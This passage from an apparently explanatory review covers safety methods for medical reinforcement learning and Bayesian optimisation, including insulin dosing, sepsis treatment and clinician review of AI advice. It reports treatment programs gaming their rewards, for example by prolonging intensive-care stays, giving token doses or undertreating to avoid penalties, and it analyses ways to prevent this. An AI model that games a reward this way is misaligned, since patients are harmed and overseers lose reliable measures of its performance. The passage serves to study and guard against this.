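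The rejected dose may be safe. If prediction errors follow a normal distribution, it has a 93% chance of keeping glucose above 70. If trials of similar doses later reduce the standard deviation to 7, the pessimistic prediction rises to 71 and the program can try the dose.

*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) divides the search into two stages. In the first, the program looks at the permitted settings that might extend the safe range and tries the one whose effect is most uncertain. Once the range stops growing, the program looks for the most effective setting within it.

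The method is proven to keep every trial in the first stage within the limit, with a probability that the designers choose in advance. But the proof requires designers to know how sharply the effect can change from one setting to the next, which is difficult to estimate. A fixed β of 2 gives weaker protection. A dose whose pessimistic prediction falls exactly on the limit has a 2.3% chance of crossing it. If the errors were independent, there would be a 37% chance that at least one of twenty such doses would cross it.

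The researchers tested the method on a tetraplegic patient, stimulating the spinal cord with 32 electrodes to improve the patient's grip. A bad stimulation pattern can cause pain or set back rehabilitation. In 564 trials over ten weeks, the program never chose an unsafe pattern. After about 400 trials, it was finding patterns that worked better than the physicians' best choice.

The method assumes that a setting's effect stays the same. This patient may have improved over the ten weeks, which could explain part of the gain. *Reinforcement learning for closed-loop regulation of cardiovascular system with vagus nerve stimulation* makes a similar objection to using Bayesian optimisation on the heart and circulation, whose responses change. The paper also notes that researchers have used safe Bayesian optimisation to adjust deep brain stimulation for tremor.

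The evidence for insulin comes from simulation. *Safe Bayesian Optimization using Interior-Point Methods* (2022) describes a program that chose mealtime doses for ten virtual adults. The program's score includes a penalty that grows without limit as its pessimistic prediction of glucose approaches the threshold for low glucose. It found the best dose within a few trials, and glucose never fell below the threshold. The researchers had not yet studied unmeasured disturbances such as exercise, which can make yesterday's safe dose too large today.

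### When pessimism is too slow

The pessimistic rule becomes impractical when there are many settings to adjust, because most combinations are unlike anything the program has tried. In *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems*, Wei, Yi and colleagues (2024) tested an earlier pessimistic method on an artificial problem with 1,000 settings, and the method never got beyond its starting points.

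Their own method adds the uncertainty to the prediction instead of subtracting it. With a β of 2, this optimistic rule would allow an insulin dose with a predicted low of 65 and a standard deviation of 5, because 65 + 10 = 75, which is above the limit of 70, even though glucose would have an 84% chance of falling below 70. Their analysis justifies adding the uncertainty only when designers accept less than a 50% chance that a given trial is safe.

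Wei and colleagues nevertheless used the method on a paraplegic patient with electrodes implanted at the spinal cord. They started with 132 settings based on clinical knowledge and ran another 504 trials over a month. Control improved in seven of eight muscle groups. Three of the program's settings were unsafe and caused large leg movements, but no pain or injury.

This is a much better record than the optimistic rule guarantees, probably because the researchers had used clinical knowledge to restrict the settings before the program started. They warn that the program might make more unsafe choices in an unexplored problem.

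Restricting an algorithm to safe treatments is harder when the danger differs from person to person. According to *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters*, slightly too much current in the wrong part of the brain can cause a seizure, and patients vary in how much they tolerate. In the paper's simulations, standard Bayesian optimisation also tested settings at the edges of the permitted range too often. These settings are the most likely to do harm if the limit is wrong for a patient.

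Phase 1 drug trials increase doses cautiously without a model of how the dose affects the patient. In the traditional "3+3" design, researchers give a low dose to three people. If nobody has a serious side effect, the next three people get a higher dose. If one person has a serious side effect, three more people get the same dose, and researchers raise it only if all three avoid serious side effects. If two or more people are affected, researchers stop raising the dose.

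The groups are so small that the rule often allows researchers to go past a toxic dose. If a dose causes serious side effects in 30% of people, there is a 49% chance that researchers will move on to a higher one. A side effect that occurs in one person in 50 would probably go unnoticed, since there is an 89% chance that none of six people would have it.

Developers could first limit a dosing program to a narrow range of doses, then widen the range after each group of patients has done well. Pausing between groups would give delayed harm time to appear. A program that updates itself every few minutes has no such pause unless its designers add one.

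### Changing the policy only after a safety test

Another approach leaves the current policy in place until there is good evidence that a new one is no more harmful. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, require an algorithm to meet this condition:

probability that the new policy causes more harm than the old one ≤ δ

The user chooses δ, for example 5%, and defines the harm. This requires knowing how to recognise the harm, but not what causes it. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety* explains that a medical researcher could mark the glucose records that contain dangerously low readings.

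A general version of the algorithm works in three steps:

1. It divides the data in two.
2. It uses the first part to find a promising policy that seems likely to pass the test.
3. It uses the second part to calculate a cautious estimate of how much the new policy would change the harm. If this estimate is zero or less, the algorithm returns the new policy. Otherwise, it returns "No Solution Found".

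The cautious estimate is

average change in harm + t × (standard deviation / √n)

where n is the number of records in the second part and t comes from a standard statistical table. Suppose the new policy seems to prevent 0.1 episodes of low glucose a day, with a standard deviation of 0.8. With 100 days of data and a δ of 5%, the estimate is −0.10 + 0.13 = +0.03, so the policy fails even though it will probably reduce harm. With 400 days, the estimate is −0.10 + 0.07 = −0.03, and the policy passes.

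Thomas and colleagues applied a variant of this method to the formula that people with type 1 diabetes use to calculate their insulin before a meal:

dose = (glucose − target) / CF + carbohydrate / CR

The correction factor (CF) and carbohydrate ratio (CR) are personal settings that a specialist normally adjusts every three to six months. If a person's glucose is 60 mg/dL above target and the meal contains 60 grams of carbohydrate, a CF of 30 and a CR of 10 give a dose of 2 + 6 = 8 units of insulin. Reducing the CR to 5 raises the dose to 14 units.

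The researchers ran 200 trials with one virtual adult. A standard learning algorithm often chose settings that made low glucose more common, even though its reward penalised low glucose. The algorithm with the safety test never did, and it could improve the settings with three to six months of data. However, if its true failure rate were 1%, there would still be a 13% chance of seeing no failures in 200 trials.

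This guarantee has several gaps. The test prevents a harmful change of policy, but it doesn't protect the patient while the data is being collected, when the virtual patient used settings drawn at random each day from an initial range. The test also can't approve settings outside that range. For a person whose initial range was already dangerous, it would guarantee only that the danger would not increase.

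The probability is also approximate, because the test assumes that the average change follows a normal distribution, which may not be true of rare, severe episodes. An exact test needs far more data. In a simpler example about predicting job applicants' ability, the approximate test usually returned a solution with about 1,500 records, while the exact test needed about 500,000.

δ applies to each policy update separately. If a program updated its policy every month and each update had a 5% chance of increasing harm, there would be a 46% chance of at least one harmful update in a year. Designers could use a smaller δ for each update, but the program would then need more data before it could change its policy. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, the version published in *Science* in 2019, presents the approach as a general framework, so other researchers can substitute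 better tests.

### A limit on average harm

A safety test compares a finished policy with the old one. Constrained learning builds the limit into training, so that the algorithm looks for the policy with the most reward among those that don't do too much harm:

maximise average total reward, subject to average total harm ≤ d

Designers don't have to give the harm a weight, as they did in the ventilator example. They choose only the limit d, and the algorithm finds the weight. A common way to do this uses a formula called the Lagrangian:

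score = average reward − λ × (average harm − d)

The program adjusts its policy to raise this score. After each round of training, the algorithm also adjusts the weight λ:

new λ = old λ + step size × (average harm − d), but never below zero

Suppose the limit is one hour of low glucose per patient per week, λ starts at zero, and the step size is 0.5. If the first policy causes three hours of low glucose, λ rises to 1. If the next causes two hours, λ rises to 1.5. Once the average falls below one hour, λ begins to fall, and the program may exceed the limit again.

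In this example, λ rises only after the program breaks the limit. Breaking it does no harm in a simulator, but if the program learns while treating real patients, the first ones would suffer. Starting with a large λ would help, but the designers would again have to guess a weight.

A policy that meets a limit on average harm can still be dangerous for some patients. If 99 people each have half an hour of low glucose in a week and one person has 50 hours, the average is just under one hour. Designers can set a separate limit on severe episodes, but they need data from many patients to estimate how often a rare episode occurs.

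The limit also applies only to patients like those in training. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* examines this problem with eight constrained learning algorithms in a diabetes simulation, where programs recommend mealtime insulin and food. The virtual patients are children, adolescents or adults with type 1 diabetes, type 2 diabetes treated with a pump, or type 2 diabetes treated without one, which makes nine groups. In each group, the researchers trained every algorithm on one patient and tested it on nine others.

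Seven of the eight algorithms met the target of keeping the training patient's glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL more than 80% of the time. With new patients, all seven missed the target, and their time in that range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points. The eighth had done badly even with the training patient.

The new patients differed in traits the programs could not observe, such as how strongly insulin affected them. Training on a single patient is an extreme test, and a developer who trained on hundreds would probably see a smaller gap. But real patients differ in more ways than virtual ones.

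### Filters that override a dose

The researchers restored much of the lost safety without retraining the programs. They added a filter that checks each recommendation before the patient receives it. What the filter does depends on the patient's current glucose:

- Below 60 mg/dL, it blocks insulin and recommends sugar or other carbohydrate.
- From 60 to just under 80, it leaves the program's recommendation alone.
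- At 80 or above, it forecasts glucose for the program's preferred options and makes an option less likely if glucose would go too low or too high.

A separate neural network makes the forecasts by combining several general patterns of glucose change, weighted to fit the patient's recent readings. The filter can therefore adapt to a new patient without changing the program's policy.

The table shows four of the algorithms. PPO-Lag uses the λ method, and CPO restricts the size of each policy update so that the harm limit should still hold. CUP did best with the training patients and PCPO did worst. The last three columns give the change in time in range, in percentage points, when the researchers added the filter.

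| Algorithm | Training patients | New patients | Filter, type 1 | Filter, type 2 with pump | Filter, type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |

With the filter, PPO-Lag gained about 9 points on average across the three groups, nearly as much as it had lost with new patients. CUP recovered less than 3 of the 12 points it had lost. The filter mostly chooses among the program's preferred options, so it helps little when all of them are bad. In type 2 patients without a pump, it also made glucose less stable under three of the algorithms, including PPO-Lag.

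A simpler filter with fixed rules, like those that suspend insulin in some pumps, often did worse than no filter. It responded to high glucose with a large dose of insulin, which could push glucose too low. It then recommended food, which raised it again.

The forecasting filter's guarantee depends on accurate forecasts. The filter rejects doses predicted to take glucose below 80 mg/dL, which is 10 above the clinical limit of 70. If forecasts are more than 10 mg/dL too high at most 5% of the time, a dose that passes the check will keep glucose at or above 70 at least 95% of the time. In the simulator, the average error over two hours was about 3 mg/dL. An unannounced meal or sudden stress could make the error much larger, and injected insulin can keep working after the two hours are over.

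The filter makes a risky dose less likely but does not rule it out. It also does nothing when glucose is between 60 and 80, because small errors in this range caused it to recommend sugar too often. A patient at 65 already has low glucose, but the filter would not stop the program from recommending more insulin. A device maker could add a simple rule to block insulin in this range, though the maker would need to check that the rule didn't cause the same swings as the fixed-rule filter.

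### Staying close to the records

Pessimism can also help a program avoid doses that rarely appear in the hospital records it learns from. The program can subtract a penalty from each treatment's estimated value, with a larger penalty for treatments that have fewer examples.

The table applies this to the invented sepsis example, in which a rare dose looked better than usual care because only five patients received it and four survived. It subtracts two or three standard errors, which measure uncertainty, from each average.

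| | Usual care, 500 patients | Rare dose, 5 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated value | −20 | +60 |
| Minus two standard errors | −29 | −12 |
| Minus three standard errors | −33 | −47 |

Even with a penalty of two standard errors, the program still chooses the rare dose. Setting the strength of the penalty is therefore a safety decision, and the records alone don't show which strength is right.

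Conservative Q-learning, a widely used method, applies a similar idea by lowering the estimated value of actions that are missing from the records. But a series of familiar actions can still lead to an unfamiliar state, as the slightly smaller insulin doses did in the cost experiments.

Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, therefore restrict states as well as actions. They train a classifier, which they call a guardian, to recognise combinations of patient condition and treatment that lie outside the records. The program then learns under a limit on how often it may reach such combinations:

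average number of steps outside the records, with later steps discounted ≤ limit

They tested this on 18,923 intensive care stays of patients with sepsis, with fluids and vasopressors as the treatments. They also set limits to keep patients' oxygen saturation at 92% or above and their urine output at 0.5 millilitres per kilogram per hour or above. The table shows how often each policy matched the doctors' decisions and the estimated share of patients who would die under it.

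| Policy | Agreement with doctors | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | | 6.3% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 79% | 4.9% |
| Conservative Q-learning with guardian | 91% | 5.5% |
| Constrained learning without guardian | Almost none | No estimate |
| Constrained learning with guardian | 55% | 1.4% |

The third and fourth comparisons show why the guardian matters. Without it, constrained learning produced a policy that almost never matched the doctors' choices. Its score for abrupt changes in fluids was 76 times theirs, even though it had to stay within the limits on oxygen and urine. Those limits depended on predictions from a model that had little information about such treatment.

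The estimated fall in deaths from 6.3% to 1.4% is hard to believe, because hidden confounding could account for much of it. Yan and colleagues also set the program's reward to 1 divided by an organ failure score. Lowering a patient's score from 2 to 1 therefore adds about 66 times as much reward as lowering it from 12 to 11, so improvements in the sickest patients add very little.

The researchers proved that a policy meeting the guardian's limit will, with high probability, stay within what the records cover for a set number of steps. The proof uses one kind of classifier, but the experiment used a simpler approximation, so the proof doesn't fully cover the tested program. The guardian also checks only whether a treatment is familiar from the records. Reducing vasopressors for a dying patient is common in the records, so the guardian could allow the same reduction for someone who might recover.

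### States with no way back

A program can also learn what to avoid from records of deaths. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) defines a medical dead-end as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. Avoiding treatments that lead to a dead-end is easier than finding the best treatment, because the program needs to recognise only the bad options.

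They train one neural network with a reward of −1 when a patient dies and zero otherwise. With no discount for delay, the value of a treatment is then minus the lowest achievable probability of death after giving it. A second network, which gets +1 when a patient recovers, provides a check. The value Q from the first network sets a limit on how often a policy may choose a treatment:

probability of choosing the treatment ≤ 1 + Q

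If a treatment leads to death or a dead-end with a probability of 80%, Q is at most −0.8 and the policy may choose the treatment no more than 20% of the time. This limit is weak for medicine, because a policy that chose the treatment 20% of the time would have a 16% chance of leading the patient to death or a dead-end through that treatment alone. A hospital would presumably want to forbid such a treatment if a safer one were available.

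The researchers trained the networks on sepsis records and tested them on 2,660 patients who survived and 282 who died. They assessed a patient's state by the median value across all treatments, and raised a red flag when the first network's estimated risk of death was above 25% and the second's estimated chance of recovery was below 75%. These thresholds separated survivors from non-survivors well, but they are far from indicating certain death.

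Up to 48 hours before death, the method identified 2.7% of the patients who died as having reached a dead-end, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. Survivors outnumbered deaths by more than nine to one, so if both rates apply to the whole test group, the method flagged about eight patients who died and five who lived.

Flags that persisted were more reliable. About a third of the patients who died (roughly 92 people) had a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors (roughly 13 people). Still, about one in eight patients flagged for that long survived.

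Fatemi and colleagues also found that, in the hours before a first flag, patients often received treatments estimated to be less safe than the available alternatives. They suggest that better choices might have prevented some dead-ends. However, the sickest patients may simply have received the most aggressive treatment. The researchers also did not test the method at another hospital or ask clinicians to review its advice.

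Fatemi and colleagues counted a patient's last record as death even when staff had disconnected life support or the patient had asked to stop treatment. The networks may therefore have learned to recognise patients whose doctors had given up hope, including some who might have lived. The researchers say that nobody should use the flags alone to deny a patient treatment. If a hospital did, flagged patients could die because they went untreated, and the flags would seem correct.

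## How can a treatment reward be made harder to game?

Limits on what a program may do leave its reward unchanged, so the program is still rewarded for any harmful treatment that the limits miss. Designers can reduce this incentive by changing the reward, most simply by subtracting points for decisions that clinicians already know are dangerous.

### Penalties for named hazards

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, tried this with the AI Clinician, the sepsis program whose reward was survival. Clinicians on the team defined four unsafe decisions, which amount to giving far too much or too little of either drug. The table covers 984,269 recorded decision points. It shows how often patients were at risk of each unsafe decision and how often their clinicians made it. Central venous pressure, measured in a large vein near the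 heart, is a rough guide to how much fluid is in the patient's circulation.

| Unsafe decision | Patient at risk | Clinicians did it |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no fluid and no vasopressor, despite low blood pressure | 29,089 | 54% |
| Maximum vasopressor, despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 3% |
| No fluid, despite low blood pressure and low central venous pressure | 661 | 54% |
| Maximum fluid, despite normal blood pressure and signs of fluid overload | 9,409 | 37% |

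The researchers subtracted 30 points from the reward for each unsafe decision and retrained the AI Clinician. Clinicians had made 21,489 unsafe decisions. The original AI Clinician would have made 20,079, and the retrained version 18,929.

The retrained program kept 94% of the original's unsafe choices. These made up only 1.9% of all decision points, but a patient was at risk at no more than 16% of those points. So when a patient was at risk, the program still chose the unsafe option at least 12% of the time.

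A penalty discourages a decision without forbidding it. If survival is still worth 100 points and death −100, as in the original program, the program will accept a single 30-point penalty whenever it estimates that the decision raises the chance of survival by more than 15 percentage points. Such estimates can be badly wrong for rarely given doses. Averaging across patients may also weaken the penalty. If the retrained program still sorts patients into 750 states, and a tenth of the patients in one state have very low blood pressure, the average penalty for leaving that state untreated is 3 points.

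The program can also avoid the penalty without giving useful treatment. The rule about low blood pressure applies only if the patient gets no vasopressor at all, so even the smallest dose avoids the penalty. The retrained program recommended more low-dose vasopressor. Festor and colleagues suggest that it was correcting untreated low blood pressure. That may be right, but the number of rule violations would be the same if the doses were too small to help.

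A rule that blocked the four decisions outright would bring the count to zero, but it could also block deliberate treatment. Although two of the researchers call the decisions "unquestionably dangerous" in the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), the journal article acknowledges that clinicians probably made some of them on purpose. After some brain haemorrhages, for example, doctors use vasopressors to keep blood pressure abnormally high.

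The evaluation has two weaknesses. The researchers judged the program on the same four decisions they had penalised, and they had adjusted the size of the penalty by trial and error until the policy changed. A fairer test would count hazards that the reward didn't penalise. Festor and colleagues name several, such as giving rapid fluids to patients with heart failure.

They also report that safety improved with little loss of performance, because the estimated value fell only from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for the clinicians. But the new reward includes penalties that the old one lacked, so the two values are on different scales. Scoring both policies on survival alone would have been more informative. The estimates also look unreliable. On a scale from −100 to 100, 99.5 implies that almost no patients die and 0 implies that half do, but fewer than a quarter of the patients in the original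 study died.

### Points for staying stable

Designers often add points for stable vital signs, because a reward for survival gives little information about which decisions helped. The program can then earn points by keeping a patient in intensive care.

Suppose a program earns one point for each hour a patient is stable and 15 points for a discharge. After 15 hours, keeping the patient has earned as much as an immediate discharge, and it earns more from then on. Discharging the patient later is better still, since the program collects both rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 per hour, an endless run of stable hours is worth 100 points, so the discharge bonus would have to exceed 100 for immediate discharge to earn more than waiting.

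Yousuf and colleagues subtracted a point every hour from their ventilator reward so that the program would not gain by delaying discharge. Rewarding stability only if the patient survives, much as Lin and colleagues rewarded format only when an answer was correct, would not be enough, because the program would still gain by keeping survivors longer.

Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, pay for improvement instead. They give each patient state s a health score Φ(s), called a potential, and reward the program for the change in it:

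reward = γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here γ is the discount factor. When the program adds up its discounted rewards, every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel:

total = γ^T × Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

T is the number of steps. In the invented example below, a patient's health score rises from 4 to 8 over ten hours, and the patient is then stable and ready to leave.

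| Reward | Discharged when ready | Kept 30 hours longer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point per stable hour, 15 at discharge, no discount | 15 | 45 |
| Change in health score, no discount | 4 | 4 |
| Change in health score, discount of 0.99 per hour | 3.2 | 1.4 |

The extra 30 hours now earn nothing, and with discounting they cost the program points.

The drawback, as with Yu and colleagues' reward for driving pressure, is that bad days in between cost the program little or nothing.

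Potentials are safest when added to a reward that is already right. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding such a term does not change which policy is best. Xu and colleagues leave out the survival reward, so they lose that guarantee. In effect, they reward a surrogate endpoint, good measurements at the end of the record, and their program can still receive a high total for a patient who dies a day later.

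They add two more terms, and both can cause problems. One shrinks the potential over time to discourage long stays. In their sample reward for ventilation, the potential halves every 48 hours, so after a week a full recovery counts for about 9% of what it would have on the first day, before the usual discounting. A program therefore earns little reward for helping patients who recover slowly.

The other term subtracts points for treatment, to discourage excessive doses. In the sample reward for sepsis, the potential ranges from 0 to 1, and each hour on the lowest dose of vasopressor subtracts 0.0625 points. Sixteen hours at that dose cancel out the largest possible gain in the potential. A program trained on this reward would have an incentive to undertreat anybody who needs the drug for a day. Xu and colleagues used a learning method that stays close to clinicians' choices, which should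 limit the undertreatment.

### Does paying for change work better?

Xu and colleagues used language models to write the reward functions, then used hospital records to train policies for sepsis, ventilation and continuous dialysis. The table gives the estimated value of each policy, where values closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |
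| Trained on survival only | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
| Trained on survival plus points for patients' condition | −17.7 | −24.3 | −35.6 |
| Trained on change in potential | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |

In sepsis and ventilation, the gains over the combined reward are larger than chance would explain. In dialysis, the gain is only 0.8 points, which is small compared with the width of the new policy's confidence interval, about −53 to −17.

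Xu and colleagues conclude that, in both ventilation and dialysis, the combined reward led programs to collect stability points by keeping patients safe without improving their condition. They infer this from low scores and did not check whether those policies would delay recovery. The dialysis scores hardly differ, so they offer little support for the conclusion. Collecting stability points is a reasonable explanation for the low ventilation scores, but a policy can score badly for many other reasons.

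The scores also depend on the reward used for evaluation. The researchers evaluated every policy with a reward written by another language model, DeepSeek-R1, so a policy trained only on survival may have lost points for ignoring something its training didn't reward.

Their way of screening rewards is useful even if one doubts the results. Before training anything, they wrote 20 candidate rewards and calculated the total each would have given for the patients in the records. They then checked whether the total was higher for patients who survived with stable organ function, whether it relied on out-of-date measurements, and whether it favoured improvement achieved with small doses. For ventilation, dropping the change-in-potential form cut the correlation with survival and organ function from 0.69 to 0.41. A low correlation is a good reason to reject a reward, but a high one is weaker evidence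 for accepting it, because Pan and colleagues found that programs can hack proxies that correlate well with the true reward.

Another instruction was to leave out measurements that treatment directly controls, because a program can raise them without making the patient better. The sepsis reward still includes mean blood pressure, which doctors give vasopressors to raise.

### Inferring a reward from clinicians' decisions

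Clinicians rarely write down how they weigh low blood pressure against the risks of a drug, but their decisions partly reveal it. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from recorded decisions to a reward that would explain them. A common version models a clinician as choosing each treatment with probability proportional to e^value, where the value is the total future reward. It then searches for the reward that makes the recorded choices most likely.

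The algorithm's weakness is that it treats what clinicians did as evidence of what they wanted. In Festor and colleagues' data, clinicians left low blood pressure essentially untreated in 15,630 of 29,089 cases. If the algorithm could not distinguish these cases, it would infer that the reward for leaving them untreated was ln(15,630 / 13,459) = 0.15 higher than for treating them. A program that maximised this reward would leave all 29,089 untreated, although clinicians did so only about half the time.

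Many of these decisions may have been sensible. The untreated patients tended to have milder organ failure and lower lactate, so clinicians may have tolerated a low reading in patients who were otherwise fairly well. An algorithm that also used those measurements could learn when to do the same. But some of the patients were probably dying, and in other cases the staff may have been short of time. The data didn't record either of these circumstances.

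Habits that clinicians share are a harder problem when a reward is inferred from their decisions. Clinicians were more likely to give maximum fluid to fluid-overloaded patients when urine output was low. Festor and colleagues describe this as a common decision that may do harm and fail to help the kidneys. An inferred reward would treat it as a preference, and adding data from more hospitals with the same habit would increase confidence in that inference. Such a reward could reasonably be used as a draft for clinicians to criticise, but training on it directly would be risky.

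### Repairing a flawed reward

Asking clinicians to judge a course of treatment avoids some of this, because they can disapprove of something they often do. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use such judgements to correct a reward that designers have already written. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Train a program on the current reward.
2. Collect courses of treatment from that program and from a reference policy, such as an imitation of ordinary care.
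3. Ask which course is better, for many pairs containing one of each.
4. Fit a correction to the answers and add it to the original reward.

The method assumes that the probability of preferring course A to course B is 1 / (1 + e^(B's total reward − A's total reward)). Many corrections would fit the same answers, so the researchers restrict the choice. If the original reward already ranks a pair correctly, they keep the correction for both courses near zero. If it ranks a pair wrongly, they favor lowering the worse course's reward over raising the better one's. Without this last restriction, the program in a simple grid game came to overvalue whatever the reference policy did and stopped looking for anything better.

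The researchers tested the method on the glucose simulator, starting from the reward that led programs to save money at the expense of health. The repaired reward produced near-optimal treatment by the health measure. It outperformed both rewards learned from preferences alone and the occupancy penalties that keep a program close to ordinary care. Those penalties depend on a good reference policy, and the researchers had built theirs from only a few demonstrations.

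Training glucose programs for much longer on the repaired reward eventually made the patients' health worse, presumably because the programs had found treatments that nobody had compared. A team using this method would need to limit training to about the length used during the repair, or go back and ask for more judgements.

The answers came from the health formula rather than from clinicians, because expert judgements would have cost too much. Each round for glucose used 39 courses from each policy, which made 1,521 pairs, and each course covered up to six and a half days. At one minute per pair, a clinician would need about 25 hours per round.

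Real answers would also be less consistent, and in the grid game, doubling the randomness of the answers made the results worse. A bias that most clinicians share could be more harmful than random disagreement, because the correction would learn the bias. The second step also requires running a program trained on a reward that may be dangerous, which is acceptable only in a simulator.

### Rewards from a written description

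*Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) describes a way to design a reward without running any policy in the environment. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, first produce a short list of measurable features and a likely range for each. For glucose control, the features might include hours of low glucose and total insulin. The method then makes up treatment summaries by picking a value for each feature from its range.

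A language model reads a description of the goals, then chooses between two of these summaries at a time. The two differ in at most two features, and the model's choices determine the weights. A designer may find it easier to choose between two concrete cases than to say how many units of insulin should count as much as an hour of low glucose, and the same could be true of a language model.

The researchers compared this with asking a language model to write the reward directly. They ranked 500 simulated courses by each reward and measured how closely the order matched the true reward's order. A score of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order. They tried two versions of the true reward for glucose and two levels of detail in the description.

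| True reward | Description | Reward written directly | Reward from comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health risk | Realistic | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Health risk | Very detailed | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Cost and risk of death | Realistic | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Cost and risk of death | Very detailed | 0.84 | 0.95 |

A score of 0.85 means that the two rewards rank about 92% of pairs the same way, while 0.27 means about 64%. A more detailed description did not help the model write the health reward directly, even though it came from a model that had seen the true formula. These scores are averages of three runs, and the directly written health rewards varied a lot between runs. The comparison method also does not work for every reward, as it scored about zero on one of the traffic rewards, where direct writing scored 0.27.

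The researchers did not train a program on any of these rewards. The 500 courses came from programs that were learning to maximise the true reward, so they are unlikely to include the strange treatments a program would discover by maximising one of the new rewards. A reward can therefore rank ordinary courses almost perfectly and still score a harmful treatment highest.

### Checking a reward before training and use

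A team can first check the reward on paper by asking, for each term, how a program could earn points with treatments that don't help the patient.

| The reward pays for | A way to collect it without helping | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Clotting tests in range | Give heparin just before each test | Test at times the program can't predict |
| Stable hours | Delay discharge | Pay for improvement |
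| Giving something for low blood pressure | Give a token dose | Penalise pressure that stays low |
| Using less of a drug | Withhold treatment | Charge only for unusually high doses |
| Good final measurements | Discharge patients at their best moment | Count deaths and readmissions afterwards |

The team can then write about ten invented courses of treatment, calculate the reward for each, and have clinicians rank them without seeing the scores. Ten courses give 45 pairs to compare. If the clinicians order a pair differently from the scores, either the reward omits something or the clinicians overlooked something. This check would have exposed a flaw in Xu and colleagues' sample sepsis reward, which penalizes treatment so heavily that a patient who recovers fully after a day on a low-dose vasopressor scores worse than one who gets no treatment and doesn't improve.

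After training, the team should test the policy on outcomes that the reward leaves out. For a sepsis program, these could include kidney injury, abnormal heart rhythms and fluids given to people with heart failure. The team has to choose them before training starts. If it adjusts the reward after seeing the results, those outcomes have influenced the reward, so the next test needs different ones. Without a good simulator, the results will also include errors from off-policy evaluation.

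The same tests should include very simple policies, such as giving no treatment, following a fixed protocol or always making the clinicians' most common choice. If giving no treatment scores well in patients who clearly need treatment, the test is broken. If a fixed protocol does as well as the program, the hospital has little reason to accept a policy that is harder to inspect. Xu and colleagues compared their policies with clinicians and with programs trained on other rewards, but not with a fixed treatment rule.

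Finally, clinicians should read individual cases, including those with the highest scores and those where the program's score most exceeds that of ordinary care. If 5% of these cases involve an exploit that a reader would recognise, reading 20 gives a 64% chance of finding at least one, and reading 60 gives a 95% chance. The readers need to see each patient's whole stay, because a program that keeps someone in intensive care for three unnecessary days may still give a reasonable dose every hour.

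## Can clinicians catch unsafe recommendations?

Most clinical AI still relies on a doctor to stop bad advice. Someone testing a policy can read a patient's whole stay, but a doctor on the ward usually sees one recommendation at a time, with other patients waiting. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026) notes that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. It calls the assumption that clinicians will catch errors fragile, because they have little time and can't inspect the systems. Researchers have tested this assumption by deliberately giving doctors bad advice.

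### Dangerous doses in a simulated ward

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) studied 38 intensive care doctors in a mock intensive care room with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis and prescribed fluids and a vasopressor for the next hour. They then saw what they believed was an AI recommendation and could change their doses.

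The researchers had in fact written the recommendations themselves. Each doctor saw four safe recommendations and two extreme ones, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaky heart valves and high blood pressure.

The doctors said whether they would stop each recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. They would have stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones. They would have either stopped or asked for a senior opinion on 92% of the unsafe ones, which leaves about six that they would have let through. Some of those requests for a senior opinion may have been habit rather than suspicion, since doctors had asked for help in 40% of cases before they saw any recommendation.

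Access to a senior colleague probably helped junior doctors most. They asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for senior doctors, and the two groups stopped or referred similar shares of the unsafe advice. In one unsafe case per doctor, the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two doctors, both junior, then accepted advice they had been about to stop.

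Doctors on a real ward would probably catch fewer unsafe recommendations than those in the study. The study's unsafe doses were extreme, and its doctors were under no time pressure and knew that nobody had yet tested the system prospectively. They also committed to their own dose before seeing the AI's, which may have made a strange recommendation easier to notice. Hospitals could copy that step, although the study had no comparison group to test whether it helped.

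Doctors in this study also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. Suppose a system makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 100 are unsafe. At the study's rates, doctors would stop 83 of the unsafe ones and 2,871 of the safe ones. Fewer than 3% of the stopped recommendations would be unsafe, so a hospital that wanted to learn from its doctors' objections would have to sort through thousands of them.

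### Do explanations help?

Designers often add explanations so that doctors can see when a recommendation rests on poor reasoning. In the simulated ward, the screen showed four explanations with each recommendation, including the predicted effect on deaths and the measurements that had most influenced the advice. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports where the doctors looked, using data from the 19 whose eye-tracking glasses worked well enough.

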